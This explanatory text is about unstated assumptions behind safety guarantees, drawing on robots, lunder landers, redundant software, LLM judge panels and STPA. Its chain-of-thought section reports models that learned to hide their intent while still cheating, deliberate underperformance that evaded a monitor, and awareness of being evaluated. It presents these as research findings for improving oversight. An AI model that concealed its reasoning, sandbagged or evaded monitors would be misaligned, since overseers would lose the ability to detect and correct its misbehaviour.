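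Suppose the company with the warehouse robot switches to cheaper wheels. The new wheels have the same diameter and fit the same axles, but they grip the floor less, so the robot brakes at 1.0 m/s² instead of 1.5. The filter still brakes when the measured distance drops to 1.00 m. The robot now needs 0.15 + 1.13 + 0.10 = 1.38 m, and in the worst case it would hit an obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. No alarm would go off, because the filter still receives the same kind of reading and sends the same kind of brake command. The mechanic checked that the wheels fit, and the software team had no code changes to review.

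Interfaces usually specify the form of what passes between components, such as an axle's size or a measurement's units. The filter relies on the wheel's grip, but no message to the filter includes it.

### A correct altitude reading that the software rejected

In April 2023, the Japanese company ispace tried to land its first spacecraft, HAKUTO-R Mission 1, on the Moon. The lander had an inertial unit to track its own motion and a laser rangefinder to measure its distance to the ground. SpaceNews reports that the two instruments' altitudes agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater. There the rangefinder's reading jumped by about 3 km because the ground had dropped away. The reading was correct, but the lander's own estimate did not jump with it because an inertial unit cannot detect the ground.

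The lander's software had a filter that rejected any altitude measurement too far from its estimate, so that a faulty sensor could not disrupt the landing. The software classified a jump in the rangefinder's readings as a sensor fault and blocked the readings from then on (ispace, 2023). The lander slowed to less than 1 m/s, as planned, but its estimated altitude reached zero when it was still about 5 km above the surface. At that speed, it would have taken well over an hour to descend. It ran out of fuel first and hit the ground at more than 100 m/s.

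The filter guaranteed that a broken rangefinder would not mislead the lander, assuming that a large gap between measurement and estimate meant the rangefinder was broken. This was reasonable for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters, where a sudden 3 km jump in the measurement would almost certainly be a fault. But ispace moved the landing to Atlas Crater after the critical design review, the stage at which engineers approve a detailed design. The move broke the assumption, because a working rangefinder has to produce the same jump when it crosses a 3 km cliff.

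Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, said the company changed the landing site "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for itself and the customers whose equipment it carried. ispace ran many landing simulations, but by its own account they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Retesting after a change therefore helps only if the team knows which features of the old situation the design relied on. The US company Draper had developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because of the requirements it had given Draper.

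A filter that readmitted the rangefinder once its readings had been consistent for a while might have saved the lander, since a broken sensor is unlikely to report a smooth descent. The software could also have treated an estimated altitude of zero without a touchdown as a sign that the estimate was wrong. But these remedies are easier to think of after a crash, and a filter that readmits sensors readily protects less against broken ones.

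ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025 for a different reason. Its rangefinder gave valid readings too late for the lander to slow down. ispace (2025) ruled out the landing software and concluded that the rangefinder had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. According to *Moon Monday #228*, this was a different rangefinder from the first mission's because the vendor had discontinued the earlier model. The substitution may not have caused the crash, since ispace has not said that the old model would have worked. But the old model's good performance in 2023 was no evidence about the new one. ispace expected choosing new sensors and testing more widely to add up to 1.5 billion yen to the cost of its next two missions.

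### Why rewards can make a chain of thought misleading

A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can detect a plan to misbehave before the model carries it out. This works because models usually write out intermediate steps when a task is difficult. It also depends on the assumption that training has not rewarded the model for how its chain of thought looks.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a simple program or another language model. If it scores only the result, the model gains nothing directly by making its reasoning look good. If the grader also sees the reasoning and penalises any stated plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing down the plan.

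Suppose, hypothetically, that a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 coding tasks and states its plan in 90 of them. A monitor that catches every stated plan raises 90 alarms. After training with such a grader, the model cheats on 80 tasks and states its plan in 20. Alarms have fallen by 78%, but cheating has fallen by only 20%. Engineers who relied on the number of alarms would greatly overestimate the model's improvement, even though the monitor still worked exactly as built.

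An experiment that OpenAI published in March 2025 produced this effect. Its researchers had GPT-4o read a more advanced model's chains of thought while that model was being trained on coding tasks. This monitor was much better at detecting cheating than one given only the model's actions and outputs. But when the researchers penalised the model for the reasoning that the monitor flagged, it learned to hide its intent and often went on cheating.

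*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warned that oversight based on reading a model's chain of thought may be fragile. It recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, the extent to which a monitor can catch what a model does wrong. By then, developers knew that graders should not see the reasoning, so this assumption was no longer unstated, but they still had to make sure that it held in every training environment.

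### Accidental training on the chain of thought

In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chains of thought. The error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, all of them in office work, a small set of STEM tasks, or tasks in which the model operates a computer through its graphical interface. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for which Anthropic gives no figure.

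The reward code was meant to guarantee a score for each attempt, and chain-of-thought monitoring relied on that score not depending on the reasoning. The faulty environments broke this assumption without any visible sign, because reward code returns a number and training continues whether or not the transcript it receives includes the reasoning.

A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total will return the same score whatever the reasoning contains, even if the program has access to it. But Anthropic says that in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which are learned models that score how good a response is. Such a model could easily mark down an attempt for a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic accepts that the error would have put some pressure on the reasoning, but does not know whether the effect was significant.

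When Anthropic researchers replaced Mythos Preview's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved the problems just as well, so it was not storing hidden information in the exact wording. But the test cannot detect thoughts the model left out, and penalizing a model for stating its intentions would tend to make it omit them. Anthropic has "little confidence" that any frontier model's reasoning text is complete. It relies on the weaker claim that a model cannot do sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about something without writing it down.

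OpenAI had a similar accident. According to *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, graders had access to the chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts, but it is unclear whether that is a share of all the model's reinforcement learning or only part of it. OpenAI discovered the problem by scanning past training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect training on the chain of thought. Redwood hopes that the system will prevent a recurrence.

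OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Access to the reasoning had made no easily measurable difference to the graders' scores. The models' monitorability score had stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training, and when OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, it found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also cited experiments in which it had graded reasoning on purpose. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the reasoning properties it measured did not change.

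Redwood's reviewer mostly agrees and estimates that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. In every million attempts, the affected grader would score 15,000. Suppose the model mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those, and the grader lowers the score only then. The penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million, too few to show up in the graders' average scores. Over a very long training run, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while its monitorability score, which comes from other tasks, stayed the same.

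OpenAI's comparison of graders could also have missed larger effects. Redwood points out two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time because their prompts differ slightly. That noise would hide a 1% effect of access. Whether an effect that small could matter depends on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI did, which the company keeps secret for commercial reasons. Redwood says a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting its evidence selectively would not find the analysis convincing at all.

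The reviewer puts the chance that the accident suppressed mentions of power-seeking or similar goals at perhaps 3%. Even then, a monitor would probably still catch harmful actions, because the model would have to reason about how to carry them out. The main loss would be early evidence of a bad goal that the model is not yet acting on.

Redwood thinks other parts of training may affect monitorability more than this accident did. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model can inherit misleading habits of reasoning. Rewarding a model for how its answers look can also change its reasoning, even if the grader never receives that reasoning. A developer who fixed every faulty grader would therefore still have to measure whether monitoring worked.

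### Less readable reasoning without direct grading

The finding by OpenAI that models rarely obey instructions about the form of their reasoning dates from March 2026, and it was out of date within six months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the following rates for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
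| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra can also solve harder mathematics problems than Sol without a chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured difficulty by the time a person would need, and found that the level a model could handle rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 minutes for Astra. Anthropic's weaker claim, that sophisticated reasoning has to appear in the text, may still be true of Astra, but its reasoning on a mathematics problem that takes a person half an hour would no longer have to appear there.

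OpenAI is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought did not cause the change. The guarantee weakened even though its best-known assumption held, as far as OpenAI can tell. It had also depended on models needing to write out their reasoning, which was a limitation of earlier models rather than a design choice.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces changes like these to several stages of development. Models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can do more without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give a model more control over its reasoning text. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in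 AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports, based on AISI's own tests, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

Chains of thought are still useful. Most of the drop in Astra's score came from shorter or empty chains of thought, and its monitorability mostly recovered where it wrote at length. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Monitors that could also read the model's actions caught nearly all attempts in several tests of deliberate sabotage. The most worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it tends to do. In one test, however, Astra wrote much less reasoning after merely learning that a monitor was present.

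Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three of the deliberately degraded models they tested. The method trains on the chain of thought but uses no monitor, so the model gets no reward for text that merely looks harmless to one. It is too early to tell whether the method would work on a model like Astra.

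### Deciding what to check again

Change control is the practice of deciding, before a change takes effect, which earlier checks it invalidates. The safest policy would be to repeat every test after every change, but few organisations could afford it. A cheaper policy is to record what each guarantee depends on and, when a component changes, to repeat the checks for every guarantee that depends on it. For the cases in this section, the record might look like this:

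| Change | Assumption it can break | New check |
|---|---|---|
| Different wheels on the robot | The robot brakes at 1.5 m/s² | Measure the stopping distance on the warehouse floor |
| A new landing site | The ground never drops far enough to look like a sensor fault | Simulate the descent over the new route's terrain |
| A replacement rangefinder | It gives valid readings as early as the old one did | Test it over the full range of distances and speeds |
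| A new grader or training environment | The score does not depend on the reasoning | Replace the reasoning, keep the actions and answer, and see whether the score changes |
| A new or retrained model | The model writes down the reasoning that the monitor needs | Measure the monitor's miss rate on the new model |
| A new monitor, or a new prompt for it | It catches what the old one caught | Run it on saved transcripts from the current model |

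A new monitor can be checked on saved transcripts, because the model that wrote them has not changed. A new model requires new transcripts, so checking it takes more work. The test for graders has to allow for some graders giving slightly different scores each time. The test would catch a grader that often reacts to the reasoning, but could miss the rare penalties that worry Redwood.

A monitor's failure rate depends on both the monitor and the model it watches. OpenAI told two models, Sol and Astra, to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of the questions that Sol deliberately failed, but fewer than 11% of those that Astra deliberately failed. A company that had tested the monitor on Sol and then switched to Astra would have wrongly expected it to keep catching almost every case.

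The statistics behind a measured failure rate make the same assumption. Suppose that a monitor catches all n of the bad attempts in a test. The highest miss rate p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If there are no misses in 300 attempts, the miss rate is probably below 1%. This holds only if later attempts resemble those in the test, and a new model may behave differently. Until engineers test the new model, n is zero and the formula gives no limit. The old result is still a reasonable first guess after a small update, but the change from Sol to Astra shows how wrong it can be.

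Contract theory has a formal test for replacements, called refinement, under which a new component must assume no more and guarantee no less than the old one. Engineers might be able to show from a rangefinder's specifications that it meets this test, but with a large language model they have little choice except to measure its behavior.

The tests also change. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the latest ones, because it has since changed its graders, datasets and policies. To find out whether a new model is worse than the old one, a developer has to run both through the current test.

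Change control works only if somebody notices the change. The provider of an online language model can update it without changing its name, and a purchasing department may treat new wheels as routine maintenance. One remedy is to put an exact version number in the interface and prevent the system from starting with a version that engineers have not tested. This would not have caught ispace's change of landing site, because the site had no version number, so someone also has to decide which plans and operating conditions count as components.

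A developer also needs to decide in advance what happens if a check fails. OpenAI released Astra despite its lower monitorability because it did better than Sol in tests of whether it respects security and safety restrictions. Those tests have a weakness too. Apollo Research evaluated Astra before its release and found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring decline further beyond a limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it does not specify that limit in the system card.

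## Layers that are assumed to fail independently

A developer whose monitor has become weaker may still have several other safeguards, but multiplying their miss rates to estimate their combined protection assumes that they fail independently. Suppose three checks each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and an action causes harm only if all three miss it. If the misses are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets through (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01), but if all three checks miss the same actions, one in a hundred does, which is no better than using a single check.

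For checks A, B and C, the exact formula is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A did) × P(C misses, given that A and B did)

Multiplying the three separate rates assumes that the dangerous actions A misses are no harder for B to catch than other dangerous actions. Testing B alone cannot confirm this, because it depends on which actions A misses.

### When correlation matters

In other systems, safety requires every guarantee to hold. For example, the care robot's plan, operating conditions and movements all had to be safe. If three guarantees each hold 99% of the time, all three hold together between 97% and 99% of the time, depending on how their failures are related. If the failures are independent, the figure is 97.03%. The table gives the chance of harm in both arrangements when each layer fails 1% of the time.

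| How often the failures overlap | Harm needs all three to fail | Harm needs only one to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 3% |
| As often as chance predicts | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Always | 1% | 1% |

Consider three layers that each fail 1% of the time. If any one failure is enough to cause harm, the chance of harm ranges from 3% when the failures never overlap to 1% when they overlap completely. If harm requires all three layers to fail, the chance is one in a million when the failures are independent and 1% when they overlap completely, a 10,000-fold increase.

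When any of three checks can block an action, a dangerous action gets through only if all three miss it, while a harmless action is blocked if even one raises a false alarm. Testing each check separately therefore lets engineers predict the overall number of false alarms fairly well, but not the overall number of missed dangers.

Even a small common cause can make the multiplied figure far too low. Reliability engineers use a beta factor, β, for the share of a layer's failures whose cause also disables the other layers. If each layer fails with probability p, all three fail together with a probability of about

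βp + ((1 − β)p)³

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the first term. With β = 1%, it is still about one in 10,000. The surge of requests in the San Francisco blackout was this kind of common cause.

Layers can also fail together without sharing any equipment, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose that 10% of the obstacles in the warehouse are glass, and that each of three sensors misses 10% of the glass obstacles and none of the others. Each sensor then misses 1% of all obstacles. Even if their misses on glass are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1³ of the obstacles, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate an engineer would get by multiplying the three 1% miss rates together.

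Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time and are independent, they would all fail at once one time in ten billion. If they were perfectly correlated, they would all fail 10% of the time, which is worse than a single method that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of them. One shared way of failing is that a method may make AI systems perform worse, which gives developers a reason to skip it. Their analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible common causes of failure but doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

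### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate people would fail independently. In N-version programming, several such versions run in parallel and the system uses the majority's output. Some proponents argued that each version could then be less reliable than a single program would have to be.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with each other. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson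 ran all 27 on a million more. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a trusted reference program.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the tests. From the individual failure rates, Knight and Leveson calculated the probability P that two or more programs would fail on the same test if their failures were independent. With n tests and K observed joint failures, they used the statistic

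z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would imply about 126 joint failures in a million tests. There were 1,255, including two tests on which eight programs failed. The resulting z statistic was about 100.5, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

Programmers working separately had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer's arithmetic had limited precision. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 tests and a second program fail 37 of the same tests. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so using two separate groups had not prevented these faults.

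Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own later study had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that they found no evidence that the later study had tested independence. It had counted identical faults, but programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They added that a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected independence.

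In Knight and Leveson's data, the average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a group of three, so voting made failures about 18 times rarer. If the versions had been independent, their individual rates imply that voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer. Anyone who relied on the independent figure would have expected far too few failures. Knight and Leveson did not conclude that N-version programming was useless, but they warned that a system of several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted. They also cautioned that their result came from one small program.

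*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs that AI agents wrote in three programming languages. It found 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Much of this reduction came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting works well when only one program has a fault, but it cannot correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

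### Shared errors among language models

Developers often have one language model check another, or use several as a panel. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and one with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the smaller leaderboard and 42% on the larger. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. The wrong answers of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models had different developers and architectures.

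These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the rate at which two monitors would miss the same danger. They apply more directly when one model grades another, since a judge that makes the same mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of grading by having nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that,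 across 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes. These models are now old, so newer ones may not follow the same trend.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine more recent models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

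Kohli converts such correlations into a number of effective votes. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ (phi), it is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so an "error" could be a reasonable minority reading. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

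### What makes failures less correlated

Using models from different companies helped little in Kohli's test. The three most correlated pairs of judges all came from different families, and a panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.9 effective votes. Mixing models helps somewhat more when they write programs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among programs from different models achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 27% or less for programs from one model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, which are often the ones safety layers have to handle.

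A check that works in a different way is more promising. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran five checks on 560 agent actions that a safe system should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the other four were language models acting as judges. These are the results for two pairs:

| Pair | Missed separately | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
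| Fixed rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but seven joint misses are too few to establish that they were independent. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a part of the test they weren't designed for, mostly cloud services and software infrastructure. On another team's collection of risky commands, the rules and judges were only about halfway between full correlation and independence. Nobody in the main test was trying to get past the checks. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, so only the judge could catch it.

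A layer's own score is also a poor guide to what it adds. When Yang gave the rule layer extra patterns for cloud services, it missed about a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but it caught nothing new that a panel of three judges had missed. By contrast, *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one judge on a panel with a separate verification signal. The signal corrected some close votes, which made the panel more accurate even though the number of effective votes did not measurably change.

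One of Yang's judges referred 47 dangerous actions to human reviewers. It missed 1.4% of all dangerous actions if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they do not. The lower figure is right only if the reviewers stop all 47.

Layers need separate data and infrastructure as well as different methods. Two monitors that read the same summary of an agent's actions will both miss whatever the summary leaves out, and two monitors on the same server will both stop if it fails. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a redundant system. A provider of online models can reduce diversity less visibly by substituting one model for another. In Yang's study, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches of requests to one judge with a different model version from the one requested, and usually only a field in the log showed the change. A company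 that pays for two different models should therefore check which ones respond.

Partly correlated layers are still worth having. In Yang's table, the second judge cut the miss rate from 10.5% to 5.2%. Adding a layer that can only block actions never lets more dangerous ones through, as long as nobody weakens another layer because of it. Its drawbacks are its cost and its false alarms. Voting is riskier because a new voter can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Removing one of Kohli's nine judges made the panel 1.3 percentage points more accurate.

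### Measuring joint failure

Engineers can measure joint failure by running every layer on the same dangerous cases and counting those that all of them miss. Two of the 560 actions got past all five of Yang's checks, even with requests for review counted as catches. Multiplying the checks' separate miss rates predicts a joint miss rate of about four in a million, roughly a thousand times lower than the observed rate. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04% to 1.3%, but even its lower end is more than 100 times the prediction.

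By the 3/n rule, directly supporting a joint miss rate of one in a million would take about three million dangerous cases. Multiplying three layers' separate miss rates of 1% appears to give the same result from only 300 cases, but this assumes that the layers fail independently, which 300 cases are too few to show. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify this assumption at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs.

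Testing B only on the cases that A missed saves some work. If A misses 1% of dangerous cases, 30,000 of them will produce about 300 misses. If B then catches all 300, its miss rate on the cases A misses is probably below 1%, and the joint rate is below about 0.01%. The engineers run B only about 300 times, but they still need 30,000 dangerous cases.

They can also create dangerous cases deliberately. *JuryProbe* (2026) measures how often a panel's judges all miss the same corrupted factual claims, and flags risky approvals to be checked against evidence. Planted errors are much easier to collect than real ones, but the result applies to real errors only if both kinds are about equally hard to detect.

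If any layer can block an action, the layers' combined miss rate is no higher than that of the best single layer, even if engineers don't know how much the layers' failures overlap. Three checks that each miss 1% will together miss at most 1%, and only testing them together can justify a lower limit.

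## How engineers find assumptions that nobody wrote down

Engineers can test whether two layers fail independently only if they realise the design depends on it, and many assumptions never occur to anyone. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a rental car company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device. The device disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. When a car ferry sailed, the parked rental cars moved with their engines off, and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

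The device worked as designed, but the design assumed that a car moves with its engine off only when somebody is stealing it. The device was harmless to honest customers only if that was true, and it was false for cars on ferries. Testing would not have revealed this unless a tester happened to think of a ferry.

### STPA on an agent that refunds customers

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding unsafe interactions, including those between components that work correctly. Analysts describe the system as a set of controllers, which may be people or software, that give commands and use feedback to decide what to do next. The analysts then list unsafe commands, explain how each could happen, and write constraints to prevent them.

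Suppose an online shop uses an LLM agent to answer customers. The agent can tell a payment service to refund an order, and it checks the order record first to avoid paying twice. A manager has to approve any refund over $100.

In step one, the analysts choose the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is that the shop loses money, and one hazard is that it refunds more than the customer paid. The analysts then restate the hazard as a safety constraint: the refunds on an order must never add up to more than its price.

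In step two, they draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who commands what and what feedback each one receives. The manager approves large refunds, the agent sends refund commands, and the payment service pays the customer. Once the bank confirms a payment, the payment service updates the order record. This record is the agent's only feedback about earlier refunds.

Step three is to consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

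| Type of unsafe command | Example for a refund |
|---|---|
| Not giving it | The agent refuses a customer who has returned the goods |
| Giving it | The agent refunds an order that the shop has already refunded in full |
| Giving it too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays before the returned goods arrive |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing it too long | Does not apply, because a refund is a single command |

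The analysts list an unsafe command even if another layer should block it, because that layer might not work in the situation at hand.

In step four, they look for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. For the double refund, suppose the bank takes ten minutes to confirm a payment. A customer gets an $80 refund, opens a new chat two minutes later and asks again. The agent checks the order record, finds no refund and sends another $80. The manager sees neither payment, because each is under $100.

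The unstated assumption in this scenario is that the order record includes every refund the agent has already requested. The agent's check could rule out a double payment only if this was true, and it was false because the payment service waited for the bank before recording the refund. The payment service could instead record each refund as pending straight away. Better still, it could reject any refund that would take the total refunded above the order's price. That would work even if the agent misread the record, but the payment service would have to know the price and count pending refunds.

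### What STPA has found in AI systems

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. The tools for listing events, changing them and sending email all work correctly. But the agent violates an assumption that the user's privacy depends on, that details of one event will not appear in an email about another.

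Doshi and colleagues turned the resulting requirements into two rules that software can check. Every email must leave out data that its recipient is not allowed to see, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event. They then used Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for violations. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but once the rules were added, it found none in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length. They tested only a model, and a real agent would also need correct privacy labels and separate software to enforce the rules. Because the researchers chose the example themselves, it is better evidence that engineers can turn a hazard into a rule than that STPA finds unexpected hazards.

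In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI company whose coding agent can change the company's own software. They reconstructed the company's safeguards from public documents. One unsafe command they identified was a shutdown order that comes after the agent has already done harm. Where the documents specify a delay for human review, a person reviews a suspicious interaction about 30 minutes after it ends. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take 180 actions in that time.

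The shutdown command guarantees that the agent stops, but it prevents harm only if somebody learns of the problem early enough. A slow monitoring process breaks that assumption even if its alerts are always accurate. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also describes badly timed commands as a particular difficulty, because AI systems and the people controlling them can work at very different speeds.

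Carlucci and colleagues also found four tasks that the public documents assign to nobody, including pausing a model and reporting incidents to the regulator. The companies may well have people doing these tasks without saying so publicly. The study did not confirm that any of the hazards it identified occur in practice. Doing so would require access to a company's internal data.

### Checking assumptions over a system's life

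An assumption can be true when a system is launched and false a few years later. Leveson (2014), in *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, proposed checking assumptions to get early warning of accidents. Engineers would record each important assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it is no longer true.

Her main example is TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its requirements allowed for up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, on the assumption that traffic would not get denser for 20 years. They also allowed for two aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because commercial aircraft flew at no more than 600. Denser traffic or faster aircraft would therefore be a reason to recheck the design.

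In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, and an air traffic controller had given conflicting instructions. TCAS could keep aircraft apart in such a conflict only if pilots followed it rather than the controller. Its designers relied on airlines to train pilots to do this, but one airline had not done so for a long time. The control centre was supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for a while it had been using only one at night. Maintenance work had disabled the controller's audible collision alert without his knowledge. Leveson argues that checks on training and staffing could have given warning before the crash.

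She distinguishes several ways to protect an assumption. Shaping actions make it less likely to fail, such as recording pending refunds immediately in the refund example. Hedging actions, such as a daily limit on total refunds, prepare for its failure. A signpost is an event that triggers a new check, such as a change of bank, because the new bank might take longer to confirm payments.

Checks are useful only if somebody acts on the results. Leveson notes that people tend to explain away unwelcome warnings, so she recommends agreeing on the response in advance. She also suggests that the person responsible may need to be independent of the project's managers, who have deadlines.

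### Parts designed for an unknown car

A company that makes chips or sensors often doesn't know which car they will end up in. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, lets it develop such a part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier makes assumptions about what the car will require, designs the part to match and lists its assumptions of use in a safety manual. The car maker or other integrator has to confirm them. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every one. The method is common, and Renesas, another chip maker, develops most of its safety products this way.

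Suppose a supplier sells a distance sensor for automatic braking. The supplier assumes that a car can tolerate a wrong reading for 200 milliseconds. The sensor detects its own faults within 50 milliseconds and then sends a fault signal. In the safety manual, the supplier therefore tells the car maker to check for this signal at least every 100 milliseconds, so that the car detects a fault within 150 milliseconds at worst.

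The car maker's safety engineers must confirm that their car can tolerate 200 milliseconds, and its programmers must make the braking software check the signal often enough. If the programmers receive only a description of the sensor's messages, they might check every 200 milliseconds to save computing time. The sensor and the software would each pass their own tests, but a fault could then go unnoticed for 250 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 7.5 metres.

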